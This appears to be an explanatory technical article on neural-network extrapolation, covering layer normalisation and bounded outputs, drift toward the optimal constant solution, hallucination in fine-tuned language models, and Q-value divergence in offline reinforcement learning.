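Take a network with one input x and three units whose values are x, 1 and −1. The last two ignore the input and consist only of a bias. Normalisation turns the first value into √2·x/√(x² + 3). If the output layer multiplies this by √2 and ignores the other two units, the network computes

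f(x) = 2x / √(x² + 3)

This fits the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) exactly. It gives 1.73 at x = 3 and 1.97 at x = 10, and never reaches 2. As x grows, the two biases become negligible beside it, so the normalised vector nearly stops changing. If a network with many inputs normalises its first layer, the normalised vector along a ray generally approaches the normalised version of Wu, where W is the layer's weight matrix and u is the ray's direction.

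### How high the plateau can be

If we replace the biases 1 and −1 with B and −B, and adjust the output weight so that the network still fits the three points, the output levels off at √(1 + 3B²). This is 2 for B = 1, 17.3 for B = 10 and 1,732 for B = 1,000. Each network's output is bounded, but no single bound holds for every network that fits the data.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) give a general version of this as Proposition 3.4 of *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They insert a normalised layer with large opposing biases into an existing network. Within the training range, the new layer passes its input on almost unchanged, so the network keeps its fit. Larger biases extend the range over which the modified network behaves like the original. A useful guarantee must therefore account for which weights training selects.

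Their main theorems do this in the NTK regime, for the prediction averaged over random initial weights. Theorem 3.1 covers fully connected networks of ReLUs or similar units, without layer normalisation. For some finite training sets, the average prediction of such a network grows without limit. The proof uses data in which every pair of inputs forms an angle of less than 90 degrees and at least one label is nonzero. Uncentred images usually meet the angle condition because pixel values are never negative, but inputs scattered evenly around the origin in high dimensions rarely do.

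Theorem 3.2 shows that one layer normalisation, placed anywhere in the network, keeps K(x, x) below a fixed constant for every input x. Without it, K(x, x) grows because a larger input produces larger values in the later layers and makes the output more sensitive to the earlier weights. Normalisation removes the first effect. It offsets the second because its derivative involves dividing by the standard deviation, which grows as fast as the values being normalised.

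For a network with one hidden layer and normalisation just before the ReLU, the kernel from the previous section simply loses the factor |x| |x′|. It then depends only on the angle between the two inputs, with the constant 1 appended as before, and K(x, x) is 1 everywhere. Solving for the α's with the five points from x² gives these predictions:

| Input | True square | NTK regime, no normalisation | NTK regime, layer normalisation |
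|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 21.2 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 214 | 5.0 |

The plateau of 5.0 is slightly above the largest label, 4, and well above the average label, 2, which is the optimal constant solution (OCS) for squared error. A network's output can therefore level off without reverting to the OCS.

Theorem 3.3 uses the limit on the kernel to derive a limit on the average prediction, for any finite training set and any input. This second limit rises with the number of examples and the size of the largest label, and when two training inputs are almost interchangeable under the kernel. If such a pair has different labels, fitting both requires very large α's, which can produce large outputs elsewhere. Ziomek and colleagues describe the limit as a worst case that may be far from typical. They extend it to GELU and the similar SiLU, and under certain conditions to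 other architectures that start with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation.

### Bounded predictions in trained networks

To see whether finite networks behave this way, Ziomek and colleagues fitted ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units to samples from a sine, a straight line and a parabola. They compared a network without layer normalisation to three others that had it before the first hidden layer, the last, or all of them, and repeated each fit from five random starts. The output of the unnormalised network continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of the other three soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation made little difference.

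On the straight-line data, therefore, only the network without normalisation extrapolated correctly. Ziomek and colleagues stress that a stable prediction can be wrong, and that continuing a linear trend is right for some datasets.

In their protein experiment, stability did improve accuracy. The dataset has 45,730 examples, each with nine physical and chemical features. The task is to predict a measure of the distance between atoms in two versions of a structure. The researchers trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. The table shows R² averaged over ten random starts.

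| Method | Smaller proteins, held out | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On familiar proteins, the methods were nearly equal. On larger ones, the network without normalisation made more extreme predictions. Every network's errors grew with surface area, but this network's grew fastest. XGBoost normally adds up decision trees, which output constants beyond the range of their data, so its predictions level off like those of the normalised networks. It still did worst, which suggests that the normalised networks benefited both from levelling off and from where they did so.

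Ziomek and colleagues also predicted people's ages from photographs. They trained small networks on features from a fixed image network, using faces from four ethnic categories, and tested them on faces from a fifth category labelled "Others". Over 250 random starts, networks with normalisation before the first hidden layer averaged an R² of 0.47 on the new category and 0.68 on the familiar ones. With normalisation before every layer, the averages were 0.42 and 0.66. Networks with normalisation only before the second layer did worse on the new category, and those without normalisation did worst.

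This test uses unfamiliar inputs rather than large ones, so a theorem about inputs of unlimited size does not by itself explain the gain. The position of the normalisation also mattered here, unlike with the proteins, and the theorems do not predict which position is best.

When a network's output controls actions, limiting that output helps only if the limit is low enough. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a network that sets the voltages in a robot arm from camera images and receives brighter pixels than it did in training. Layer normalisation keeps the voltages bounded, but they could still level off above what the motors can take. Similarly, a normalised Q-function can overestimate an action's value. Rocha and colleagues add that a wrong answer in the middle of the usual range is in one respect more dangerous than a diverging one, because it arouses less suspicion.

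### What happens when a transformer's input vector grows

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe a design that has stayed remarkably consistent across most major models. Each token's vector h passes through a series of blocks, which alternate between two types. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Every block adds its result to the vector:

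new h = h + F(Norm(h))

This arrangement is called pre-norm because the normalisation comes before the block's computation F. Norm is often RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, without subtracting the mean. After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

Neither type of transformer block is piecewise linear. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors, with weights that come from a softmax over products of pairs of vectors. The usual feed-forward block, SwiGLU, applies SiLU to one linear function of its input and multiplies the result by another. On its own, its output could grow with the square of the size of its input.

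Text inputs also cannot move along a ray. The vocabulary is finite and each token has one fixed embedding, so no text can produce the embedding of "dog" multiplied by ten. If the length of the text is limited, the number of possible inputs is also finite. But a researcher with access to the model could multiply one embedding by a growing factor, and the effect is easy to work out.

Suppose the embedding is tu, where u has length 1. The first block receives the normalised vector, whose length is √d whatever t is. The same is true of every later block. An attention block's output is limited because it averages vectors of limited size, and a feed-forward block's output is limited because it is a continuous function of a vector of fixed length. Let M be the sum of the largest outputs that the blocks can produce. After the last block, the vector is

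h = tu + r, where r has length at most M

M does not depend on t, so a large enough t makes r negligible. If M were 50, an embedding of length 500 would leave h within 6 degrees of u, and one of length 5,000 within 0.6 degrees. The final normalisation discards the length, so with an output matrix W the scores tend to

√d · Wu

This is a constant set by the direction of the embedding. The blocks no longer contribute to it, so the prediction at that position no longer depends on the rest of the text. Predictions at later positions still depend on their own context, and the enlarged token contributes a fixed signal to each attention block.

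Since the scores approach a limit, the model's confidence approaches a value below 1, whereas in the theorem of Hein and colleagues it tends to 1. That value can still be extremely close to 1. In a model with 4,096 values per token, √d is 64, so two rows of W that differ by a vector of length 0.5 can produce scores up to 32 apart. With two candidate tokens, a gap of 32 gives a confidence of about 0.99999999999999.

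The argument depends on the final normalisation. A network with the same blocks but a plain linear output layer would compute W(tu + r), which grows in proportion to t unless Wu is zero. Its output could be unbounded even if it contained many normalisation layers, because the skip connections carry the embedding around all of them.

### Very large vectors in ordinary models

Something close to this thought experiment happens inside ordinary language models. Sun and colleagues studied "massive activations", in which a few entries of a few tokens' vectors become several orders of magnitude larger than usual. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, one or two early blocks typically add these large values. Later blocks add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the vectors' directions hardly change, and these tokens' normalised vectors stay nearly the same through the middle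 of the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's vector suddenly grows at one layer and skip connections preserve it afterwards.

Near the end of the network, however, a few blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the large entries before the final normalisation. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the large entries appear at block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them. This works because the late blocks learned in training to match the size of these entries, but blocks with bounded outputs cannot cancel an embedding that can be arbitrarily long.

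These blocks also show that M can be very large. The constant limit is certain to appear eventually, but perhaps only once an embedding is thousands of times its normal length. Kan and colleagues prove that the pre-norm training objective alone does not bound the size of the blocks' outputs. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, does bound the size of the final vector, but that bound can grow exponentially with depth.

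Some models normalise each block's output as well as its input, an arrangement known as Peri-LN. Kan and colleagues list Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples. In these models, the learned scales and offsets limit M directly. With D layers of two blocks each, the blocks can add at most 2D times the sum of the largest scale and the largest offset to the average absolute value of the vector's entries. For 32 layers with scales of 1 and no offsets, the limit is 64.

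### Which models the ReLU theorems cover

Zhu (2025) notes in *Transformers without Normalization* that virtually all modern networks use normalisation layers. The ReLU theorems still apply to some of these networks, depending on the kind of normalisation. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, uses averages over many training examples. After training, those averages are normally fixed, so the operation is linear and a ReLU network that contains it remains piecewise linear.

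| Network | Do the ReLU theorems apply? | Output far along a ray |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no normalisation | Yes | Straight line |
| ReLU, batch normalisation with fixed averages | Yes | Straight line |
| GELU or SiLU, fully connected, no normalisation | Approximately | Approaches a straight line |
| ReLU, layer normalisation on every route | No | Levels off |
| Pre-norm transformer with final normalisation | No | Levels off as an embedding grows |
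| Pre-norm blocks with a plain linear output | No | Usually approaches a straight line |

Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers remain subject to the same geometry as other networks because each layer contains a feed-forward network. This fairly describes how a feed-forward block divides up the vectors it receives. But in a pre-norm transformer those vectors all have about the same length, so the block's behaviour on ever larger inputs is irrelevant. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim of unlimited growth to regression networks without normalisation.

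Some transformers do not use layer normalisation. Zhu's version replaces it with a scaled tanh function, which is also bounded, so the output still levels off if a tanh comes just before the output layer. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models up to the largest, GPT-2 XL. The scaling argument no longer guarantees that the output of these models levels off, although their text inputs are still finite.

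Transformers that control robots or classify images can receive continuous measurements, so their inputs can move along a ray. If the sensor readings grow together, the argument for one embedding applies to every position that receives them. For language models, the relevant differences are in direction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes this point about pre-norm transformers in general, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) adds that their internal vectors have tightly concentrated lengths in practice.

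Normalised networks still have linear regions. *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* describes how, in a feed-forward block with ReLU units, these regions form patches on a sphere, each with its own linear formula. GPT-2 uses GELU units, which blur the boundaries between patches. Lengthening a vector never moves it to another patch, but adding a different vector can, because that changes its direction. An unfamiliar text can therefore produce a vector in a patch that training rarely reached, but no patch extends to infinity.

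## Why do predictions on unfamiliar images and text often drift towards a constant?

Neural networks often give similar outputs for very different inputs when those inputs are unfamiliar. This seems to contradict the theorems about linear growth. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gathered the main evidence for this pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They propose that predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that would minimise training loss if the network ignored its input.

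### The best answer without seeing the input

The OCS depends on the loss function and the training labels.

| Loss | Network's output | OCS |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | A number | The average training label |
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean and a standard deviation | The mean and standard deviation of the training labels |

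For the five points from x², the OCS is 2 for squared error, and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.67 for the Gaussian loss. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, the OCS is 10% for each class. Returning the OCS indicates uncertainty in the Gaussian and classifier cases, but not under squared error, where it looks the same as any other prediction of 2.

### Eight datasets and three losses

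Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, which included noisy photographs, sketches of everyday objects, blurred faces, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new users. They used convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text.

To measure each shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Their shift score is the average probability the classifier gives test inputs of coming from the test set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets look alike and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Across all three losses, predictions tended to be closer to the OCS on test sets with higher scores.

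The Gaussian models' predicted standard deviation rose as the researchers rotated handwritten digits further or added more noise to photographs. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the drift, that all the network's outputs shrink towards zero.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set containing only one kind of training image would get a high shift score, although the network should handle it well. The evidence for transformers is also thin, as it comes from a single dataset of reviews. To amplify the shift, the researchers kept only the new users' reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could by itself bring predictions closer to the OCS.

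Predictions can also move towards the OCS without getting near it. Hein and colleagues' digit network was less confident on noise than on real digits, but its average confidence on noise was 0.46, still far above the OCS of about 0.1.

### How unfamiliar features fade

Training makes a layer's weights respond to the directions in which its incoming features vary. Suppose a last layer receives two features, a and b, and computes

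3a + 0.1b + 2

The training examples are (1, 0) with label 5 and (−1, 0) with label −1, so the OCS for squared error is 2. The weight of 0.1 on b is left over from initialisation, because b was 0 in both examples. An unfamiliar input with features (0, 1) has the same length as the training inputs, but the small weight keeps the layer's output at 2.1, close to the OCS. In a deep network, the signal can shrink in this way over several layers until the biases determine most of the output.

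Kang and colleagues checked this explanation in networks trained on digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the product of weights and features shrank in the later layers, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which the weights respond most strongly. They also found that setting the features at a late layer to zero, which leaves only the biases and other constants, gave an output close to the OCS.

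The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and in networks with batch or layer normalisation. Layer normalisation fixes a vector's length but not its direction, so the next layer can still respond weakly to the vector.

### A theorem for networks without biases

Kang and colleagues also analyse deep ReLU networks without biases. The networks label inputs of length at most 1 as +1 or −1, and are trained in infinitesimally small steps to minimise the sum of exp(−y·f(x)) over the examples. Kang and colleagues assume that a smaller network can separate the data, and that training finds the smallest weights for which the margin, y·f(x), is at least 1 on every example. The earlier theorems their proof relies on guarantee only that training approaches a stationary point of this minimisation problem, which may not have the smallest possible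 weights.

In a sufficiently deep and wide network, such a solution has weight matrices that are almost rank one, meaning that each responds to little besides a single direction. Theorem 4.1 concerns unfamiliar inputs whose features mostly miss this direction. If the part of the features along it has an average length of at most ε at some layer, the average size of the output is at most roughly

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

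where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. The theorem does not show that unfamiliar features do miss the direction. Kang and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, which their measurements support.

The bound is also too loose to prove that outputs shrink. Its second term tends to 1 as L grows, and C₀ is at least 1, so the bound approaches a value no lower than the margin on the training examples. An earlier step in the proof contains a sharper term, √(C^(2/L) · (L + 1)/L − 1), which tends to zero. With C = 1, the sharper term is 0.32 for 10 layers and 0.10 for 100, while the published term stays just above 1. A bound that kept the sharper term would support the proposed mechanism in very deep networks.

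A separate result covers networks with one bias, added to the output. Training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples with the smallest margin. The bias approximates the OCS only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set. For example, if 90% of all labels are +1 but the smallest-margin examples are evenly split between the two labels, the OCS for this loss is ½ ln 9 (about 1.1), while the bias is zero.

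### Unfamiliar inputs that produce a strong response

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered digit images adversarially, changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. The altered images produced larger features than the originals at every layer, and predictions moved away from the OCS.

The other exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it and raised the predicted ages. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise strengthened a feature the network already relied on, which would mean that unfamiliar inputs don't always produce a weak response.

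Later studies differ on how general the shrinking is. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained a classifier on small photographs, with only two features before the output layer so that they could plot those features. Images of house numbers, which were not in the training data, clustered near the origin.

Müller and Hein (2025) examined public pretrained image models in *Mahalanobis++* and found that unfamiliar images can have longer feature vectors than familiar ones. They argue that earlier reports of shorter vectors came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Plain-coloured images, however, often did produce short vectors. These results weaken the claim that features generally shrink on unfamiliar images, but they do not directly refute the proposed mechanism, because a long feature vector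 can still point in a direction that barely affects the next layer's output.

### Drift and linear growth in the same network

The theorems about rays apply when an input is made larger without changing its direction, as when every value in an image is multiplied by ten. Noise and changes of style mostly change the direction instead. For example, if an image with 3,072 values is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding independent noise with the same standard deviation makes the image vector about 41% longer and changes its direction by about 45 degrees.

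In the two-feature example, the unfamiliar input (0, 1) gives 2.1, close to the OCS of 2. But (0, 100) gives 12 and (0, 1,000) gives 102. A weak response to a direction makes the slope small, but the output still grows without limit as the input moves further in that direction.

The same thing happens in the NTK regime. Take the kernel K for one hidden layer without biases, and suppose that all n training inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. K is then 1 between an input and itself and c = 1/(2π), or about 0.16, between any two different inputs. For a new input of length 1, at right angles to all of them, solving for the α's gives

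prediction = average label × cn / (1 + c(n − 1))

This is 95% of the average label for 100 examples and 99.5% for 1,000. The network therefore returns almost exactly the OCS for squared error, although it fits every training label and has no biases. The prediction drifts to the OCS when the input's direction changes, but it grows linearly with the input's length because K is proportional to that length. Making the new input ten times longer multiplies the prediction by ten.

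It is reasonable to treat centred inputs in high dimensions as being at right angles to each other. Ziomek and colleagues make a related argument about the findings of Kang and colleagues: when inputs have very many dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is roughly constant for fairly small inputs, and most of that region can still count as unfamiliar. Such data also rarely meet the angle condition in their theorem on unlimited growth.

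Rocha and colleagues offer three reasons why some networks drift while others diverge. Softmax outputs cannot exceed 1, normalisation limits the size of features, and in high dimensions the output for distant inputs depends on little more than the biases. The first two reasons cannot fully explain drift towards the OCS, because a softmax output can approach complete confidence, as it does in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues saw features shrink even in networks without normalisation. The third reason matches their measurements if "distant" means a change of direction.

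### Other routes to a constant in transformers

Attention can produce a constant output in a different way. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies transformers that read a table of labelled examples together with a new case to classify. If the new case matches all the examples about equally well, attention weights them evenly and returns their average. Every such case then gets the same prediction, so the model is no more accurate than one that always predicts the same class. The result assumes this even matching and does not show that the constant is the OCS. Lengthening the vector that attention compares with the examples would magnify any differences between the matches, so here too the constant output depends more on the vector's direction than on its length.

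In language models, part of the drift appears to be learned. For next-token prediction, the OCS is the frequency of each token in the training text. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the predictions of Pythia 410M, a small language model, were closer to these frequencies when the model was more uncertain. They also identified units in the model's last feed-forward block that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the OCS.

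Other units lower confidence through the final normalisation. They add a large vector in directions that the output matrix maps nearly to zero. This barely affects the scores directly, but it lengthens the overall vector, so normalisation shrinks the part that determines the scores and moves them closer together. Stolfo and colleagues found such units in several model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2.

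### Choosing a loss with a cautious default

If predictions drift to the OCS, a designer can choose a loss whose OCS leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent either names the class of an image or abstains. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

One agent learned to predict the reward of each action by minimising squared error, and then chose the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

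0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The OCS is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so an agent whose predictions reach it will abstain. The other agent was an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy. Abstaining was never the correct label in its training data, so its OCS gives abstaining a probability of zero.

On four image datasets, the two agents earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often, the classifier almost never abstained, and the reward predictor's advantage grew.

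An ordinary classifier could also abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%, the point at which answering has an expected reward of zero. Kang and colleagues included a version of this method as an upper bound, using the shifted test data to correct the classifier's confidence. The reward predictor came fairly close to this bound without using that data. Kang and colleagues did not test a threshold on uncorrected confidence, and they say their own method is probably not the best available. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of loss matters, but not that predicting rewards is better than using a threshold.

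The default is cautious only because wrong answers are heavily penalized. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 4, the OCS for each class would be 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the same agent would guess. A cautious OCS also doesn't protect against an input that produces a strong response, as the adversarial digits did.

### Unfamiliar questions to language models

Language models are usually pretrained on a large body of text, then fine-tuned on a narrower task. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied questions that require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. They hypothesise that fine-tuning teaches the model a "blind guess" for such questions, which is the response that minimises the average loss over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. This response is the OCS for those examples alone.

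They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached 25% for each letter. When half of those answers were B and half were C, the predictions approached 50% for each of those two letters. The familiar training questions had evenly spread answers in both cases, so an OCS for the whole training set would not explain the second result.

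A test with trivia questions also separated the effect of the unfamiliar training examples from that of the whole training set. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned to randomly chosen questions, and it gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

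In reinforcement learning, the default also depended on the reward. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and increasingly abstained when it was 0.

These experiments test a narrower kind of shift than the image experiments. The test questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions, which included unfamiliar ones, so the model could learn directly how to respond to such questions. The image networks had no training examples of the shifted inputs.

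Kang and colleagues used the effect to make longer texts more accurate. They trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, using rewards from a second network called a reward model. The reward model was trained on texts scored +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one, so including a fact raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. A reward model trained on high scores for facts it cannot check will overrate unfamiliar claims and so reward the writing model for making things up.

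To avoid this, the researchers trained a conservative reward model on texts written by the pretrained model it was based on. The pretrained model and the reward model then had the same gaps in knowledge, so the claims the reward model could not check were mostly false and had low scores. They trained the standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5 instead. The table shows the average share of facts that were true.

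| Training method | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Models trained with either reward model stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward model improved accuracy mainly by reducing the number of false claims.

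## What happens when an agent maximises a learned value function outside its data?

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to go outside its training data and choose the most extreme action allowed. Because it searches for high estimates, it also finds actions whose values are overestimated.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour, such as a robot's logs, and cannot try anything out while it learns. Each entry contains a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. Q-learning adjusts the Q-function so that Q(s, a) moves towards the target

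r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The maximum covers every possible action a′ in the next state, including actions that the dataset doesn't contain for that state. The network has to extrapolate the values of those actions.

Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, explain why overestimating an action's value does more harm offline than online. An online agent that overrates an action will try it, receive a disappointing reward and correct the estimate. An offline agent never gets that correction, so the inflated estimate enters the target for the previous state and then affects the estimates for earlier states.

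Gulcehre and colleagues leave the maximum out of training. Their method estimates the value of the behaviour that produced the data, and the agent picks the highest-valued action only once it is in use. This stops errors in the value estimates from compounding during training, but the agent can still choose an untested action. The method therefore adds a training penalty to rank dataset actions from successful episodes above the alternatives.

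### Why the chosen action runs to the limit

Suppose an action a is a single number between −1 and 1, such as the force on a joint, and its true value in some state is 1 − 4(a − 0.5)². The dataset contains the actions 0, 0.2 and 0.4, whose values are 0, 0.64 and 0.96. A network that fits these points with the smallest weights continues the line through the last two, which has a slope of 1.6. It estimates a value of 1.92 at a = 1, so the agent chooses that action. The true value there is 0, lower than the 0.96 of the best action in the dataset.

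The same thing happens with several action components. If the Q-function is linear beyond the data, its highest point within the allowed range is at a corner. Each component goes to its upper limit if its slope is positive and to its lower limit if its slope is negative. To prevent this, the Q-function must stop rising before the edge of the data on every side, which is harder with more components. A robot with six joints has twelve sides, two per joint. If each side were independently as likely to slope up as down, the chance that none sloped up would be 1 in 4,096.

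The theorems about rays do not guarantee this outcome. They apply only beyond the network's last kink, and the allowed range of actions may end before that, since an extreme action is often unfamiliar without being large. But the prediction only requires the Q-function to keep rising up to the limit of that range, and Xu and colleagues found that trained networks are usually close to linear within about one radius of their data.

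*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tests the prediction on simulated robots. The researchers first trained a Q-function using the next action in the data instead of the maximum over actions. They then trained a policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The table shows the average action size as a share of the largest possible size.

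| Task | Dataset actions | Chosen actions, no normalisation | Chosen actions, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A share of 1 would mean that every component is at its limit. The researchers attribute the pattern to linear extrapolation, but the last column suggests that linearity isn't necessary. The output of a normalised network levels off along a ray, yet its maximising actions were almost as extreme. The pattern depends on whether the Q-function still rises at the edge of the data, however slowly. The averages don't show how far the chosen actions lie beyond the data, since some dataset actions may be close to the limits.

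### A feedback loop that ends in collapse

When training includes a maximum over actions, overrated actions also raise the training targets. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call the resulting feedback loop self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*.

Let x = (s, a) be a dataset entry, and let x* be the next state paired with the action that currently has the highest Q-value there. The target for Q(x) is r + γQ(x*). A training step that raises Q(x) by 0.1 also raises Q(x*) by 0.1 × K(x*, x)/K(x, x), where K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If this ratio is 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the target rises by 0.1485. The step therefore widens the gap between Q(x) and its target by 0.0485 instead of closing it, so the next step is larger and the process repeats.

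For a whole dataset, the gaps form a vector u, and a training step of size η turns it into (I + ηA)u, where

A = γK(X*, X) − K(X, X)

X lists the state-action pairs in the data, and X* lists the next states with their highest-valued actions. If A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, every step enlarges some pattern of errors, so the gaps grow without limit. Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue as a test for divergence. When the data contain a single state-action pair, this eigenvalue is γK(x*, x) − K(x, x), which is positive in the example above.

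The test assumes that the highest-valued actions have stopped changing and that K changes only in scale. Both assumptions held after some training on simulated robot tasks, though the researchers can't fully explain why. The experiments left out two common stabilisers: constraints that keep the policy close to the data, and a slowly updated copy of the network for computing targets. When the researchers varied γ, the largest eigenvalue was positive in exactly the runs whose Q-values later passed a million.

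The geometry affects K, which generally grows along a ray because the output becomes linear there. In a wide two-layer network, changing the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Since (4, 4) is about 25 times as far from the origin, the example exaggerates the effect within ordinary action limits.

Extreme actions therefore gain value fastest, so the maximisation comes to select them. When Q-values diverged, the policy's actions were almost at their maximum size, while dataset actions were much smaller. Actions cannot grow past their maximum size, which helps to explain why the selected actions stop changing.

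The theory can also predict when training will collapse. In a two-layer network, doubling every weight makes both the output and K about four times as large, so growth accelerates as the Q-values rise. With plain gradient descent, 1/Q should fall linearly and reach zero at a specific step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a collapse at step 605. Training collapsed at that step, and the network's weights and outputs became undefined.

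That run used a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane using eight fixed moves. The dataset had 100 random state-action pairs and every reward was zero, so any nonzero Q-value was an error. The forecast is strong evidence for the feedback loop, but a task with fixed moves cannot show whether continuous actions reach their limits. On the robot tasks, which used three-layer networks and the Adam optimiser, Q-values grew with the cube of the number of steps, as the theory predicts.

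Layer normalisation weakens the loop because it keeps K between a data point and a distant point below a constant. In six tasks where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, adding layer normalisation to an existing method and sampling successful episodes more often raised the average score from 29.6 to 80.8, where 100 means always reaching the goal. Without the sampling change, the score was 73.1. These scores are averages over the last ten checkpoints of training. At the best checkpoint, the score rose less, from 75.4 to 87.4, so much of the benefit came from preventing performance from collapsing late in training.

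Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the data for nine locomotion tasks, it raised one method's total score from 50 to 300 and another's from 70 to 228. With all the data, it made little difference. Weight decay and dropout, two other common techniques, did not prevent divergence.

Which layers were normalised sometimes mattered a great deal. In one of the two hardest mazes, the agent scored 0 with only the first layer normalised and 72.7 with every hidden layer normalised. In the other, the corresponding scores were 60.2 and 66.5. In the theory of Ziomek and colleagues, a single layer normalisation anywhere bounds the kernel of a very wide network, so a bounded kernel does not by itself make an agent competent.

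### Why a limit on Q-values is not enough

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, derive a direct limit on Q-values. Let ψ be the normalised values in the last hidden layer and w the output weights. Then

|Q(s, a)| = |w · ReLU(ψ)| ≤ |w| |ReLU(ψ)| ≤ |w| |ψ| ≤ |w|

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The second holds because ReLU only replaces some entries with zero, which cannot increase a vector's length. The last holds if ψ has length at most 1. If ψ instead has the usual length of √d, with no learned scale or offset, the bound for 256 units is 16|w|.

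The limit is the same for every action, so it does not affect which one ranks highest. It also covers the inputs in the data, so it cannot be lower than the highest Q-value the network has learned from them. An untested action may therefore still score higher. The small normalised network described earlier, 2x/√(x² + 3), keeps rising beyond its data, which end at x = 1, so a maximiser that could choose any x up to 10 would choose 10.

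Ball and colleagues can tolerate overestimated action values because their agent keeps acting and learning from the results. Half of each training batch comes from old data and half from the agent's own recent experience, so the agent can try an overrated action and correct the estimate. They deliberately don't force the policy to stay near the old data, since untested actions may be better. Layer normalisation only has to keep the estimates from exploding until the agent corrects them. A purely offline agent needs more than layer normalisation because it can't test its estimates by acting.

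### Making the Q-function fall outside the data

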